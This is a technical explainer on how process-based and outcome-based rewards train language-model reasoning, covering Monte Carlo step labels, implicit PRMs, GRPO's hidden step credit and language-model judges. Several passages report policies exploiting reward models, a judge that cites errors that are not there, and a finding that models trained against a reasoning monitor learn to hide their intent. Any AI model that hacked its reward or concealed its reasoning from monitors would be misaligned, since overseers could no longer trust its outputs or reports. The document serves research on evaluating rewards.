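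Hard and soft labels gave similar results before filtering, but hard labels were clearly better afterwards. The team also tried requiring more successes before a step counted as correct, and performance fell as the threshold rose. Luo and colleagues, by contrast, found that soft labels classified steps more accurately than hard ones (70.1% against 63.3%) on their own small test set. The better labelling rule seems to depend on the data, so a description of the reward should state which one the developers used.

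### Outcome information in human labels

Human labels can contain outcome information too. Uesato and colleagues showed their annotators a reference solution, and also counted a step as a mistake if the solver would have to undo it to reach the correct solution. This part of their rule is close to the hard Monte Carlo rule, since both depend on whether the right answer is still reachable.

The Monte Carlo hard label and the human label treat repaired mistakes differently. The hard label is 1 if any of N continuations succeeds, even if the completer succeeded by noticing the mistake and undoing it. The human rule doesn't count that as success. It also doesn't depend on one model's ability, so a correct step in a very hard problem should still pass. The human label is therefore better at separating bad steps from difficult problems, even though part of its definition refers to the outcome.

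The two kinds of label also overlap at the end of a solution. Uesato and colleagues note that under their rules a solution with a wrong final answer can never count as fully correct. The human label on the last step can therefore differ from the answer check only when the answer is right but the reasoning contains a mistake. When the answer is wrong, a program could have produced the same label by checking the answer key.

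This gives a policy no incentive to tamper, because the reference solution existed before the policy wrote anything, but it does undermine a claim that the raters judged the reasoning alone. A developer could test that claim by giving a second group of raters the same steps without the reference solution or the final answer, then measuring how often their labels differ from the first group's.

### Step rewards without step labels

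Some PRMs never learn from step labels at all. The developers of an *implicit PRM* train an outcome reward model on whole responses, each labelled right or wrong, but they build the model so that its score for an unfinished solution works as a *Q-value*. This is the final reward to expect after taking a particular step. The reward for a step is then the change in that expectation:

rₜ = Qₜ − Qₜ₋₁

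If γ is 1 and the solution has T steps, the rewards from step t onwards add up to

Gₜ = (Qₜ − Qₜ₋₁) + (Qₜ₊₁ − Qₜ) + … + (Q_T − Q_T₋₁) = Q_T − Qₜ₋₁

The intermediate values cancel, leaving the model's score for the finished response minus its prediction before step t. The policy therefore receives an outcome reward spread across the steps. If γ is 0, a step is rewarded for raising the prediction, which is still learned from outcome labels.

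Implicit PRMs save compute because they need no rollouts for labelling. Zhang and colleagues tested two EurusPRM models of this kind, which averaged 31.2 and 31.3 on ProcessBench. Both were among the four PRMs that often put their lowest score on the final step. A paper on such a model may describe only correct and incorrect responses in its data section, even though its method section refers to process rewards throughout.

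### Attempts at cleaner labels

More recent work tries to remove the errors in Monte Carlo labels without paying people or relying on a much larger judge. Ding and colleagues adjust a step's score for the difficulty of the problem. Let c be the share of continuations that succeed after the step, and let s be the share of the completer's solutions that succeed from scratch. The corrected score is

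min(c ÷ s, 1)

The correct step, from which the completer succeeds 5% of the time, gets a corrected score of 1 if the completer also solves that problem from scratch 5% of the time. The wrong step, with its 10% repair rate, gets only 0.125 if the completer solves its problem from scratch 80% of the time. The correction therefore puts the two steps in the right order. It can't help when all eight continuations fail, because zero divided by s is still zero, and this happens to the correct step two times in three. Ding and colleagues avoid many such cases by labelling only problems on which the completer's success rate is high enough. They use the corrected score for steps close to the first apparent mistake and hard labels elsewhere.

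With 197,000 training examples, their PRM averaged 59.1 on ProcessBench, slightly above the 56.5 for the PRM trained on human labels. The lead comes from the easier problems. On Omni-MATH the two were level, and their PRM marked only 53% of the error-free solutions as correct, compared with 86% for the human-label PRM.

Gadetsky and colleagues do without an answer key. They write a plus or minus sign after each step and read off the probability that a general-purpose language model assigns to each sign. A proposal that the first mistake is at step j gets the score

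S(j) = log p₁⁺ + log p₂⁺ + … + log pⱼ₋₁⁺ + log pⱼ⁻

where pₜ⁺ and pₜ⁻ are the probabilities of a plus and a minus after step t. The language model scores several solutions together, because it judges more reliably that way, and training pushes the PRM to propose positions with high scores. The resulting PRM averages about 48 on ProcessBench, compared with 37 for the same language model when it judges each solution separately. That is below the figures for human labels and for corrected Monte Carlo labels, but no program has compared a final answer with a key.

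This method removes one source of outcome information, but it doesn't specify whether the language model grading the steps should use a plus to mean "this step is right" or "this is going well". A capable model may also work out the final answer itself.

Training a PRM without outcome labels didn't always prevent reward hacking either, and neither did using human labels. When Gadetsky and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with a PRM based on human step labels as the only reward, training collapsed in fewer than 50 iterations because the policy exploited the PRM. With the unsupervised PRM, the same model finished training without visible hacking. Qwen2.5-7B, a more general model, eventually hacked both PRMs.

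### What to look for in a data section

The words "process supervision" in a title are weak evidence of how the steps were labeled. Phrases such as "golden answer", "completions", "rollouts" and "potential" are more informative, since they usually mean that final answers decided the step labels. A data section that uses these phrases should also specify the completer, N, the threshold for a positive label and the difficulty of the problems. Without these details, a reader can't estimate how many wrong steps got positive labels or how many correct ones didn't.

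Ding and colleagues don't run continuations from the steps of solutions with correct final answers, because that would take too much compute. If the completer usually solves the problem, they use the whole solution as a positive example, so any trace error in it counts as correct reasoning. They found that such errors are relatively rare on problems of this kind, but they label each step of these solutions only by checking the final answer.

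How a solution is divided into steps can also affect the labels. Zhang and colleagues split solutions at blank lines, while Luo and colleagues aimed for about 16 pieces of similar length, regardless of where the cuts fell. Luo and colleagues defend this by noting that many of Math-Shepherd's steps weren't coherent units of reasoning either. A label on half a sentence can still predict whether the final answer is correct, but it is unclear what it would mean for the half-sentence itself to be correct.

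For human labels, the data section should say whether raters saw the final answer or a reference solution, and how the developers chose the solutions to label. It also helps to check how the PRM was initialized. Uesato and colleagues had step labels for only 1,560 solutions, so they started their PRM from the parameters of an ORM, which had already been trained on outcome labels, and then trained it on the step labels at a low learning rate.

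A reward model's training labels don't determine what it detects, since even an ORM can learn to score steps much as a human reader would. The reported tests may help, but best-of-8 can't distinguish a PRM that evaluates the reasoning from one that predicts the answer. A more useful check is to take solutions with a correct final answer and a known mistake, and look at the score the PRM gives the mistaken step. If that score is consistently high, the PRM's reward would have reinforced the face-mask solution, including its nonsensical reasoning.

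## Checking whether an outcome reward already judges the steps

A training run described as "outcome-based" can still favour some steps over others. Bad reasoning may affect the score from a reward model that learned only from final answers. The training algorithm may also give different parts of an answer different amounts of credit, even if it receives only one score per answer.

### What an outcome reward model responds to

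Uesato and colleagues compared the step-by-step predictions of their outcome reward model (ORM) with outcome labels and human step labels for 162 validation solutions. The predictions matched the outcome labels 77% of the time and the human step labels 85% of the time, although the ORM was trained only on outcome labels.

The ORM has no answer key, so it can predict whether 12 is right either by computing the answer internally or by checking the steps for mistakes. Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognising correct steps is easier to learn. They also found that choosing solutions by ORM score reduced trace errors among solutions with correct final answers, which would not have happened if the ORM had checked only the answer.

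Some of the gap between 85% and 77% would appear even if the ORM only forecast whether the final answer would be correct. Suppose a solution has six steps, goes wrong at the fourth and ends in a wrong answer. The human labels are 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0, and the outcome labels are all 0. A good forecaster would predict success at each of the first three steps, because nothing has gone wrong yet, and failure from the fourth onwards. Its predictions would match the human labels on all six steps but the outcome labels on only three.

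The last step is a better test because the ORM no longer has to predict how the solution will end. At that step, the outcome label and the human label differ only when a solution has a right answer and a trace error, so in those cases every prediction matches exactly one of them. Uesato and colleagues found that the ORM still agreed more with the human labels, which means it must have rejected more than half of these solutions.

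That is evidence that the ORM responded to the reasoning, but there can't have been many such solutions. The labelling procedure selected problems that the policy usually got wrong, so right answers were scarce. An ORM that rejected nearly everything on hard problems would also pass this test. Ruling that out would require knowing how often the ORM rejected solutions with a right answer and sound reasoning.

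Uesato and colleagues warn against generalising from this result, for two reasons. First, it may depend on how hard it is for the model to compute the answer without reading the steps. A stronger model than their 70-billion-parameter ones from 2022 might solve the face-mask problem directly, compare its own answer with the 12 in the solution and ignore the line about two days in a day. Second, bad reasoning in mathematics rarely leads to the right answer. On a yes-or-no question, nonsense leads to the right answer about half the time, so outcome labels would teach an ORM much less about which steps are bad.

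A similar effect can occur in a language model that writes out its judgements. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes training a judge to reason about a solution, label each step and then predict whether the outcome is correct. The reward depends only on the outcome prediction, but training also made the judge better at checking individual steps. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) lists a related system, RL Tango, which trains a policy together with a model that checks its steps, and rewards both based on outcomes.

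An ORM can therefore penalise a trace for errors when a program checking the answer would give it full reward. Runs using either grader would normally be called "outcome-based", so a description of a run should state which grader it used.

### How GRPO divides one score among the steps

Even when a program checks the answers, the training algorithm can treat some steps of an answer differently from others. Several scores for the same question contain information about which steps were useful, and a widely used algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), uses that information without any special instruction. *VeriGate* (2026) states the usual view that outcome rewards "provide no direct information about which intermediate reasoning steps were useful", which is true of a single score.

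In GRPO, the policy answers the same question several times, and the grader scores each answer. The algorithm then compares each answer with the group:

advantage of an answer = (its score − the group's mean score) ÷ the group's standard deviation

Every token (a word or word fragment) in the answer receives this same advantage. Training makes the tokens more likely if the advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative.

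Sullivan and Koller (2026) prove in *GRPO is Secretly a Process Reward Model* that this credit isn't uniform when answers share an opening, though it looks uniform. Suppose a policy answers the face-mask problem four times. Answers A, B and C begin with identical text that correctly calculates six masks a day, and then diverge. A doubles six and gets 12. B also gets 12, but using the nonsensical line. C adds two to six and gets 8. D starts differently, with five masks a day, and gets 10. The scores are 1, 1, 0 and 0, so the group mean and standard deviation are both 1/2, and the advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1.

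The shared opening occurs in A, B and C, so it receives +1, +1 and −1, for a total of +1. Training therefore reinforces the opening even though one of the three answers failed. The effect would be the same if the opening had its own reward of 2/3, the mean score of the three answers. Its advantage in each answer would then be (2/3 − 1/2) ÷ 1/2 = 1/3, which again adds up to +1 across the three.

| Text | Answers containing it | Implicit reward | Advantage in each answer |
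|---|---|---|---|
| Shared opening (six masks a day) | A, B, C | 2/3 | +1/3 |
| Rest of A (sound) | A | 1 | +1 |
| Rest of B (nonsensical line) | B | 1 | +1 |
| Rest of C (wrong answer) | C | 0 | −1 |
| All of D (wrong answer) | D | 0 | −1 |

The implicit reward for the opening is a Monte Carlo step label. The policy generates the completions itself, and N is the number of answers that happen to share the opening. Sullivan and Koller prove that GRPO with outcome scores has the same training objective as a version with these step rewards, under two assumptions. The algorithm must average its objective over all tokens in the group, instead of first averaging within each answer, and it must update the policy only once on each batch of answers. They note that the first is already standard in commonly used software.

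Because the two objectives are identical, the hidden step rewards only regroup the same terms and add no information beyond the outcome scores. In the table, the nonsensical end of B gets as much credit as the sound end of A, because both lead to 12. GRPO can still distinguish promising openings from unpromising ones, but it can't tell whether reasoning is good or bad when both kinds reach the right answer.

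The implicit rewards can also discourage a good opening. In one of Sullivan and Koller's examples, three of six answers share an opening and score 1, 0 and 0, while the other three score 0.5 each. The opening's mean is 0.33 and the group's is 0.42, so training makes the opening less likely, even though the best answer begins with it. This effect is counted three times, once for each answer that contains the opening.

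Sullivan and Koller modified GRPO to divide each token's contribution by the number of answers that share that token. They first tested this on a small artificial task, where the best path began with the same move as several bad ones. In one version, ordinary GRPO never produced the best path in the last 50 training steps, while the modified algorithm produced it 75% of the time. On mathematics benchmarks, the modification raised average accuracy in three of four comparisons. How GRPO divides credit therefore affects what a policy learns, even when the grader stays the same.

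Sullivan and Koller found that shared openings were very common. They trained two copies of a 1.5-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems, one with groups of six answers and the other with groups of 36. Shared openings produced nontrivial step rewards in 99.8% of the 6,700 groups of six and in all 1,100 groups of 36.

These percentages count a group even if only two of its answers share a few words that the others lack. The fraction of each answer that falls within a shared opening matters more, because the tokens after that opening receive only the answer's own score. Sullivan and Koller found that this fraction rose sharply as the policy's accuracy levelled off, which makes sense because a policy that has settled on one approach repeats itself more. However, they used small models and one dataset. The overlap must also be exact, so two answers that make the same calculation in different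 words don't count as sharing a step.

### When outcomes teach as much as step rewards

GRPO recovers some step rewards without being designed to. In *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) prove that, under certain assumptions, learning from only the total reward for a solution is statistically no harder than learning from the reward for each step, apart from factors that grow polynomially with the number of steps.

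Their proof assumes that the outcome R is the sum of the true step rewards:

R = r₁ + r₂ + … + r_H

where H is the number of steps. The learner has a fixed collection of n solutions, all from one earlier policy, and a set of candidate reward functions that includes the true one. It picks the candidate whose step rewards add up most closely to the recorded totals. It can then fill in the missing step rewards and use any algorithm that needs them.

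A candidate can overrate one step, underrate another and still get the total right, but combining steps in different ways exposes many such errors. Suppose a task has two stages, with A or B in the first and X or Y in the second. A then X earns 0.9, B then X earns 0.5, and A then Y earns 0.6. A must be worth 0.4 more than B, and X must be worth 0.3 more than Y, so the learner can work out that B then Y would earn 0.2 without having seen that combination. It still can't tell how much of the 0.9 comes from A and how much from X, but it doesn't need to know that to choose the best combination.

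This explains the role of coverage, the theorem's most important assumption. Let C be the largest ratio, over every step in every situation, between how often a new policy takes that step there and how often the earlier policy did. With probability at least 1 − δ, the error in estimating the new policy's expected total reward is at most a constant times

H^(3/2) × √(C × log(M ÷ δ) ÷ n)

where M is the number of candidate reward functions. C has to be finite, so the data must include every step that the new policy might take, but they need not include every complete sequence of steps. The difference can be enormous. If a new policy doubles the probability of one choice at each of 20 independent steps, each choice is only twice as common as before, but the full sequence is about a million times as common.

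Two features of the bound limit its use to developers of language models. First, the error grows with H^(3/2), so for a fixed error and fixed values of the other terms, ten times as many steps could require a thousand times as many solutions. Jia and colleagues do not settle whether such factors can be removed. Second, when a language model writes one token at a time, its "situation" is all the text so far, so two solutions that have diverged never return to the same situation, unlike the two routes to X in the example. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that coverage of steps then amounts to coverage of whole solutions, so C can be astronomically large. Step rewards wouldn't solve this, because learning from them also depends on C. The two kinds of data remain comparable, but the theorem no longer guarantees that either is enough.

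The guarantee also requires data collected in advance, whereas reinforcement learning for language models usually generates new answers as the policy changes. In that setting, *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (2025) identifies "a fundamental separation between outcome-based and per-step feedback", along with conditions under which the two are statistically equivalent. The result from Jia and colleagues therefore does not prove that outcomes are always as informative as step rewards.

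### Advantages and Q-values as step rewards

Jia and colleagues also analyse step rewards that developers estimate from rollouts. Developers can reward a step with its Q-value, assuming that some policy μ makes all later choices, or with its *advantage*, which is the Q-value minus the reward expected under μ before the step. They prove that the advantage is a safe choice and that the Q-value isn't.

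Their counterexample has two decisions. Going left leads to a choice between rewards of 1 and 0, and going right leads to a choice between 2/3 and 1/2. The best plan is to go left and take the 1. Suppose μ goes left but always takes the worse reward at the second decision. Judged by the reward μ would collect after each first move, going left looks worth 0 and going right looks worth 1/2.

| Step | True reward | Q-value | Advantage |
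|---|---|---|---|
| Go left | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Then take the 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Total for left | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Go right | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Then take the 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 1/6 |
| Total for right | 2/3 | 7/6 | 2/3 |

With Q-values as rewards, going right has the higher total, so training would favour a plan that earns a third less than the best one. Q-values count the same expected reward twice, once at the first decision and again at the second. Advantages avoid this by subtracting what earlier steps already received credit for. For any policy π, the total of the advantages is, on average,

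(π's expected reward) − (μ's expected reward)

The second term does not depend on π, so the policy that maximises the advantages also maximises the original reward. The implicit PRMs described earlier rely on the same cancellation, since their step reward Qₜ − Qₜ₋₁ estimates the advantage. A soft Monte Carlo label, by contrast, estimates a Q-value, so adding up these labels over a solution can favour the wrong plan.

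This guarantee applies when γ is 1. If γ were 0, the policy's choice would depend only on the first-step advantages, which are 0 for left and 1/2 for right, so it would go right. Shortening the credit horizon changes the objective, even when the step rewards stay the same.

Preserving the best policy can also be a disadvantage. If a multi-step hack earns the highest outcome reward, it is still the best policy when the step rewards are exact advantages with γ = 1. Converting an outcome reward into step rewards this way may speed up learning, but it doesn't remove the incentive to hack.

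### Whether the distinction is empty

Process-based and outcome-based rewards may still differ, even though an ORM can learn to recognise bad steps, GRPO has step rewards built in, and Jia and colleagues prove that totals can be as informative as step rewards. Their theorem assumes that both kinds of data describe one underlying reward, which the learner receives either step by step or as a total. People who judge reasoning may be applying a different reward from the one used to score outcomes.

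Suppose two solutions to the face-mask problem reach 12, one soundly and one through the nonsensical line, and a program gives each a total reward of 1. If the step rewards must add up to that total, taking half a point from the nonsensical line means adding half a point across the other steps. A policy trained to maximise the total therefore earns the same reward whether or not it uses the line.

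With human step labels, later steps don't cancel the penalty for a mistake. If each solution has three steps, the sound one gets 1, 1, 1, for a total of 3. The other gets 1, 0, 0, for a total of 1, under Uesato and colleagues' rule that every step after the first mistake also counts as incorrect. Dividing the program's scores among the steps can't produce this difference, even with more data, because the program never recorded what the person objected to.

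The theorem does undermine a narrower claim, that a grader must score each step separately to teach good reasoning. If the person reported only the totals, 3 and 1, these would be outcome data in the theorem's terms, but they would still reflect a judgement of the reasoning. With enough varied solutions, a learner could work out which kinds of step the person rejects. The grader's standard matters more here than whether the grader gives one score or many.

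To check whether a reward depends on the reasoning, a tester can take a sound solution, introduce a mistake that leaves the final answer unchanged, and compare the total rewards for the two versions. A program that checks only answers will give both the same total, and so will exact advantages derived from its scores, but an ORM might not. A difference in one pair could be due to length or phrasing, so the tester should also make harmless edits of similar size and check whether the mistakes lower the reward more.

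## Checking what a language-model judge reads

When the grader is a language model, its prompt shows what the developers gave it and what they told it to look for. Such a judge can label individual steps, as one did for Zhang and colleagues' PRMs, or score a whole response and so supply the reward directly. That single score may reward only the answer or the reasoning as well. Reading the prompt narrows down the possibilities, but testing the judge is necessary to determine what it actually rewards.

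### From prompt to reward

*Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) describes a judge as taking an instruction, one or more responses and some context, and returning a score or a ranking. For each rollout, a program fills in a template that always includes the question and may include the policy's reasoning, its final answer, a reference answer and a *rubric* (a list of criteria). The judge usually writes some analysis and then a verdict in a fixed format, which a second program extracts and converts to a number. That program might convert "correct" to 1 and "incorrect" to 0, or rescale a mark out of 10 to lie between 0 and 1. If the judge gives several verdicts on the same response, the program can average them or take the majority.

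Many current models write a long chain of thought and then a separate reply for the user, so the place marked "response" in a judge's template might hold both or only the reply. Even the reply alone might contain a worked solution. A record of the reward should include which text the program put there.

### Four set-ups

| In the prompt, besides the question | Can the score differ between two solutions with the same answer? | Steps whose own quality can move the score |
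|---|---|---|
| Final answer only | No | None |
| Final answer and answer key | No | None |
| Reasoning and final answer | Yes | Any step the judge notices |
| Reasoning, final answer and rubric | Yes | Mainly steps that the criteria cover |

The "No" entries do not account for the judge's own randomness. A judge that sees only the answer has to know the right answer, work it out, or go by how plausible the answer looks. A judge that also has an answer key only has to compare the two, and it can accept 0.5 where the key has 1/2, which a simple program might reject. Developers also combine these set-ups, for example by giving the judge both the reasoning and the key.

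In all four cases, every step of a rollout is normally credited based on the final score. But only a judge that reads the reasoning can lower that score for a bad step when the answer is right.

With GRPO, the algorithm that compares several answers to the same question, one score at the end can single out a bad step. Suppose a policy solves the face-mask problem four times and gets 12 each time. All four solutions open with the same correct calculation of six masks a day. Two then continue soundly, and two use the nonsensical line about two days in a day. An answer check gives all four a score of 1, so no solution is better than the group's average and the policy learns nothing from them. A judge that reads the reasoning might give 1, 1, 0.4 and 0.4. The mean is 0.7 and the standard deviation 0.3, so the advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1. These cancel out over the shared opening, while the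 sound continuations keep their +1 and the nonsensical ones their −1. Training therefore discourages the part of the solution that contains the bad step, even though the judge never identified that step.

### Rewards from rubrics

A rubric tells the judge which features of a response should count. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, had a language model write 7 to 20 criteria for each question. In one version of their method, a judge decides separately whether the response meets each criterion, and a program computes

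reward = (w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + wₖcₖ) ÷ (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₖ)

where cⱼ is 1 if the response meets criterion j and 0 if it doesn't, and wⱼ is the criterion's weight. They set the weight to 1.0 for "essential" criteria, 0.7 for "important" ones and 0.3 for "optional" ones. In another version, the judge reads the whole rubric and gives a single mark out of 10.

A rubric for the face-mask problem might have two essential criteria, that the solution finds six masks a day and that it reaches 12, and an important one, that it contains no false statements. The nonsensical solution would score 2.0 ÷ 2.7, or about 0.74. Without the criterion about false statements, it would score 1. Gunjal and colleagues point out that an ordinary answer check is a rubric with a single criterion, so whether a rubric reward takes the reasoning into account depends on its criteria.

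They also tested how much the judge's prompt matters by training the same 7-billion-parameter model on medical questions with different rewards. They then tested it on 1,000 held-out questions from HealthBench, a set of clinical conversations with rubrics written by physicians. When the judge saw only the question and the response, the trained model scored 23.9%. With a reference answer in the prompt it scored 31.7%, and with a rubric 35.9%. The comparison somewhat favours the rubric, because HealthBench also scores by rubric. Much of the rubric's value came from reference answers. When the language model wrote the criteria without seeing them, the score fell to 32.0%, about the same as with a reference answer and no rubric.

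Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025) provide more direct evidence that a single score can reward process in *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model on about 9,000 maths problems in two runs that differed only in the reward. One run rewarded only the final answer. In the other, a reward model read the whole solution along with a rubric for that problem and gave a mark from 0 to 10.

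They then counted errors in the reasoning traces. The rubric reward cut *Miracle Steps*, where the right expression appears without any valid derivation, from 175 to 50. Cases where the model ignored a condition, such as dividing by x without checking that x isn't zero, fell from 232 to 113. But mistakes that didn't affect the answer rose from 67 to 118. Mang and colleagues attribute this increase to longer, more detailed solutions, which leave more room for mistakes.

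Each model also made 1,024 attempts at every problem from the 2024 AIME, a math competition. The share of problems with at least one attempt correct in both answer and reasoning rose from 26.7% to 62.6%. Most of that increase reflects better answers, since the share with at least one correct final answer rose from about 58% to about 84%. The gap between the two measures shrank by only about 10 points.

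A single model, Gemini-2.5-Pro, wrote the rubrics, marked the examples used to train the reward model, and checked the reasoning in the results. If it overlooks some kind of mistake, neither the reward nor the evaluation would catch it. Mang and colleagues compared its verdicts with those of human experts and found no bias towards the rubric-trained model, but they acknowledge that they can't separate the benefit of rubrics from the benefit of a strong teacher. Of the solutions that their reward model gave full marks, 17.6% still contained flawed reasoning.

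### When the proof is the result

In theorem proving, the result the policy must deliver is itself a chain of reasoning, and there may be no final number to compare with a key. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to write proofs in ordinary mathematical prose, with another language model as the judge. The judge's prompt contains the problem, the proof and a short rubric, but no reference solution. The judge gives 1 to a complete and rigorous proof, 0.5 to a generally sound proof with minor errors or omissions, and 0 to a proof with a fatal error or a severe gap.

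This reward is both process-based and outcome-based, because it scores the finished proof by checking whether every step holds. The judge's template has no place for the thinking that came before the final proof, so a policy could stumble on a proof through bad reasoning, write it up properly and get full marks. Mathematicians normally arrive at proofs this way, but it matters to someone who wants to know whether training shaped the hidden thinking, because this reward treats that thinking much as an answer check would.

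The judge had a trace-error problem of its own. Mathematicians scored a set of proofs, and the judge at first earned reward for predicting their scores:

reward for the judge = 1 − |predicted score − expert's score|

DeepSeek's proof judge could earn full reward for correctly giving a bad proof 0 while citing errors that weren't there. The DeepSeek researchers added a second judge, which checks whether the alleged errors exist and justify the score, and multiplied the first judge's reward by the second's rating. The second judge's average rating of the analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96 while the accuracy of the predicted scores stayed the same, so testing the scores alone would have missed the improvement.

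The policy's reward has two parts as well. The policy writes a proof and then an evaluation of it, and if the format is right, it receives

0.76 × (judge's score for the proof) + 0.24 × (accuracy of its own score) × (quality of its evaluation)

A policy can earn 1 by submitting a complete proof and rating it as complete. If the proof is fatally flawed, the policy can earn 0.24 by describing the flaws faithfully, but it earns nothing if it rates the proof as perfect. About a quarter of the reward is therefore for reporting honestly on its own work, at least as far as the judges can tell. Labelling the reward "process-based" or "outcome-based" would not show this.

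The trained model wrote, checked and revised many proofs in a long search, and human experts gave its best ones 118 out of 120 points on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate mathematics competition. This score is good evidence that the judge can recognise valid proofs, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the reward, because there was no matching run with a different reward.

### Does the verdict follow the reasoning?

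A judge may read the reasoning and still base its verdict on the answer. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) lists this among known biases as "fallacy oversight". In *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?*, Taşaltı, Hüdaverdi and Semedo (2026) tested for it in a metric that counts a maths solution only if the answer is right and a judge approves the reasoning. They made several altered copies of each of 720 correct solutions, using simple text edits so that they knew what was wrong with every copy. Three judges read each version three times, and the majority verdict counted.

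| Version of the solution | DeepSeek V4-Flash accepts | Qwen3.6 accepts | R1-distill accepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 93% | 98% | 90% |
| One number changed mid-solution, answer still right | 93% | 98% | 92% |
| Only the final answer changed | 18% | 34% | 71% |
| Same wrong answer inserted throughout the reasoning | 25% | 54% | 62% |

Changing a number in the reasoning made no measurable difference. Deleting the last quarter of the reasoning lowered acceptance by only 3 to 8 percentage points. The two larger judges, V4-Flash and Qwen3.6, became strict only when the final answer was wrong, and they became more lenient again when the reasoning contained the same wrong value. A judge that checked the mathematics should not have preferred the version with more errors. R1-distill, the small model that the metric's inventors chose, accepted most of what it read.

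Some of the judges' leniency may be justified, since a reasonable marker might forgive a single wrong number in a long solution, and Taşaltı and colleagues didn't check by hand whether each changed number mattered to later steps. But that doesn't explain why acceptance rose when the wrong answer ran through the whole solution. The judges were also evaluating finished solutions, not supplying a training reward, and none was among the strongest models available. Still, if a developer used V4-Flash with this prompt as a grader, the reward would behave almost like an answer check for errors like these, even though the judge reads the reasoning.

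Conversely, a judge asked only whether an answer is correct can be influenced by the reasoning. Tu, Ni and Bi (2026), in *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality*, asked judges this question with and without the reasoning in the prompt. On one set of factual questions, 23.2% of the answers were right. The small model Qwen3-8B accepted 57.8% of all the answers when given the answers alone and 88.0% when also given the reasoning. Claude Sonnet 4.5's acceptance rate fell from 43.0% to 18.8% with the reasoning, and its verdicts became more accurate. Better judges could evidently use the reasoning to catch mistakes, but even they accepted more answers when the reasoning came from a stronger model, DeepSeek-V3.1.

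Even changes to the reasoning that had no bearing on the answer swayed the judges. When Tu and colleagues inserted a few true but irrelevant sentences at the start of the reasoning, GPT-4o's acceptance rate fell from 48.6% to 18.4%, although its instructions were to assess the answer. So a judge told to assess the reasoning may go by the answer instead, or vice versa.

A judge's assessment can also depend on how confident the writing sounds. *Style over Substance?* (2026) tested language models as reviewers of scientific papers, using rewrites that varied in confidence and fluency. Confidence had a large effect, while fluency made little difference. When the more confident version was less fluent, every reviewer model favored it, though not always by a significant margin. A reward from such a judge could teach a policy to sound confident, which a developer might mistake for better reasoning.

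Judges can also overlook missing steps. In an example from *LogicGraph* (2026), a solution leaves out the rule that connects its premises to its conclusion. A formal checker rejects the step, but the language-model judges accept it, apparently because they fill in the missing rule themselves. This error is hard to spot from a judge's written analysis, which may state that the step follows without explaining why.

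### How a reward for the answer changes the reasoning

Keeping the reasoning out of the judge's prompt doesn't keep training from changing it. Let q be the question, c the chain of thought, a the answer and π the policy, and suppose the reward R depends only on a. A basic form of reinforcement learning changes the policy's parameters in the direction

average of R(a) × [∇ log π(c | q) + ∇ log π(a | q, c)]

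Here ∇ stands for the direction in parameter space that most increases the quantity after it. The term with π(c | q) makes the chain of thought more likely whenever the answer earns a high reward, even though the grader never reads the chain. This is how outcome-based training teaches a model to reason.

A trainer could delete that term, so that the update directly adjusts only the probability of the answer. The chain of thought might still change, because the same parameters produce both texts. For example, if a grader penalises replies that mention a competitor's product, training makes the model less likely to write the name in its replies, and possibly in its reasoning too. The strength of this spillover can't be read from the formula, and the effect could be negligible in some models. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) warns more generally that training can put pressure on the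 chain of thought even when developers don't compute the reward from it.

The results on Miracle Steps suggest that an answer-only reward might reinforce jumping to remembered answers. Mang and colleagues made their answer-trained model respond without any reasoning and collected its 64 most likely answers. The correct one was among them for 83% of the problems where the model had produced Miracle Steps, compared with 63% for problems with other trace errors. The model may have remembered some answers from its earlier training and jumped to them when a derivation failed. A program that checks only answers would give that shortcut full reward. As Mang and colleagues say, the link to memory is only a correlation. Some problems may have answers that are easier to guess.

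Letting a grader read a model's reasoning also has risks. OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) reported that a model can learn to hide its intent when it is trained under strong pressure from a monitor that reads its reasoning.

### Reading the prompt and swapping the reasoning

The prompt is the first thing to check, because it can rule out some claims at once. If the template has no place for the reasoning, the judge can't have scored it. If it does, the instructions still need a close reading. The judge in *OPV* (2025) looks for the first wrong step, but its instructions are to accept a whole solution if the conclusions are correct and at least one of the approaches is sound. It would then not penalize a wrong step in a second approach. *Beyond Scalars* (2026) uses a judge when a program can't match an answer to the key. This is not a pure outcome check,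 because the judge sees the full solution and has instructions to evaluate the reasoning too.

Next, as with outcome reward models, the tester should swap the reasoning while holding the answer fixed, and compare the change in score with the effect of harmless edits. Because a judge's verdicts vary from one run to the next, the tester should also score every version several times. Style can sway a judge, so the harmless edits should include a change of tone. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) does something similar for proof graders by having a language model rewrite proofs in another style with the same mathematics and level of rigour. The tester should also include a wrong answer with reasoning that supports it, to see whether the judge only checks that the two agree.

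Here are invented average scores out of 10 for three judges that all have the reasoning in their prompts:

| Version of the face-mask solution | Judge A | Judge B | Judge C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound reasoning, answer 12 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Same reasoning in hesitant wording, answer 12 | 9 | 9 | 5 |
| Nonsensical line about two days in a day, answer 12 | 9 | 4 | 9 |
| Confident multiplication of six by two to get 14, answer 14 | 2 | 3 | 8 |

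Judge A's score changes only when the answer does, so for these edits its reward is outcome-based, regardless of its prompt. Judge B takes off five points for the nonsensical line and none for the hesitant wording, as a reward for sound reasoning should. Judge C also responds to the text of the solution, but the rows after the first two show that it mostly rewards confident wording. A tester who compared only the first two rows might conclude that it evaluates the reasoning.

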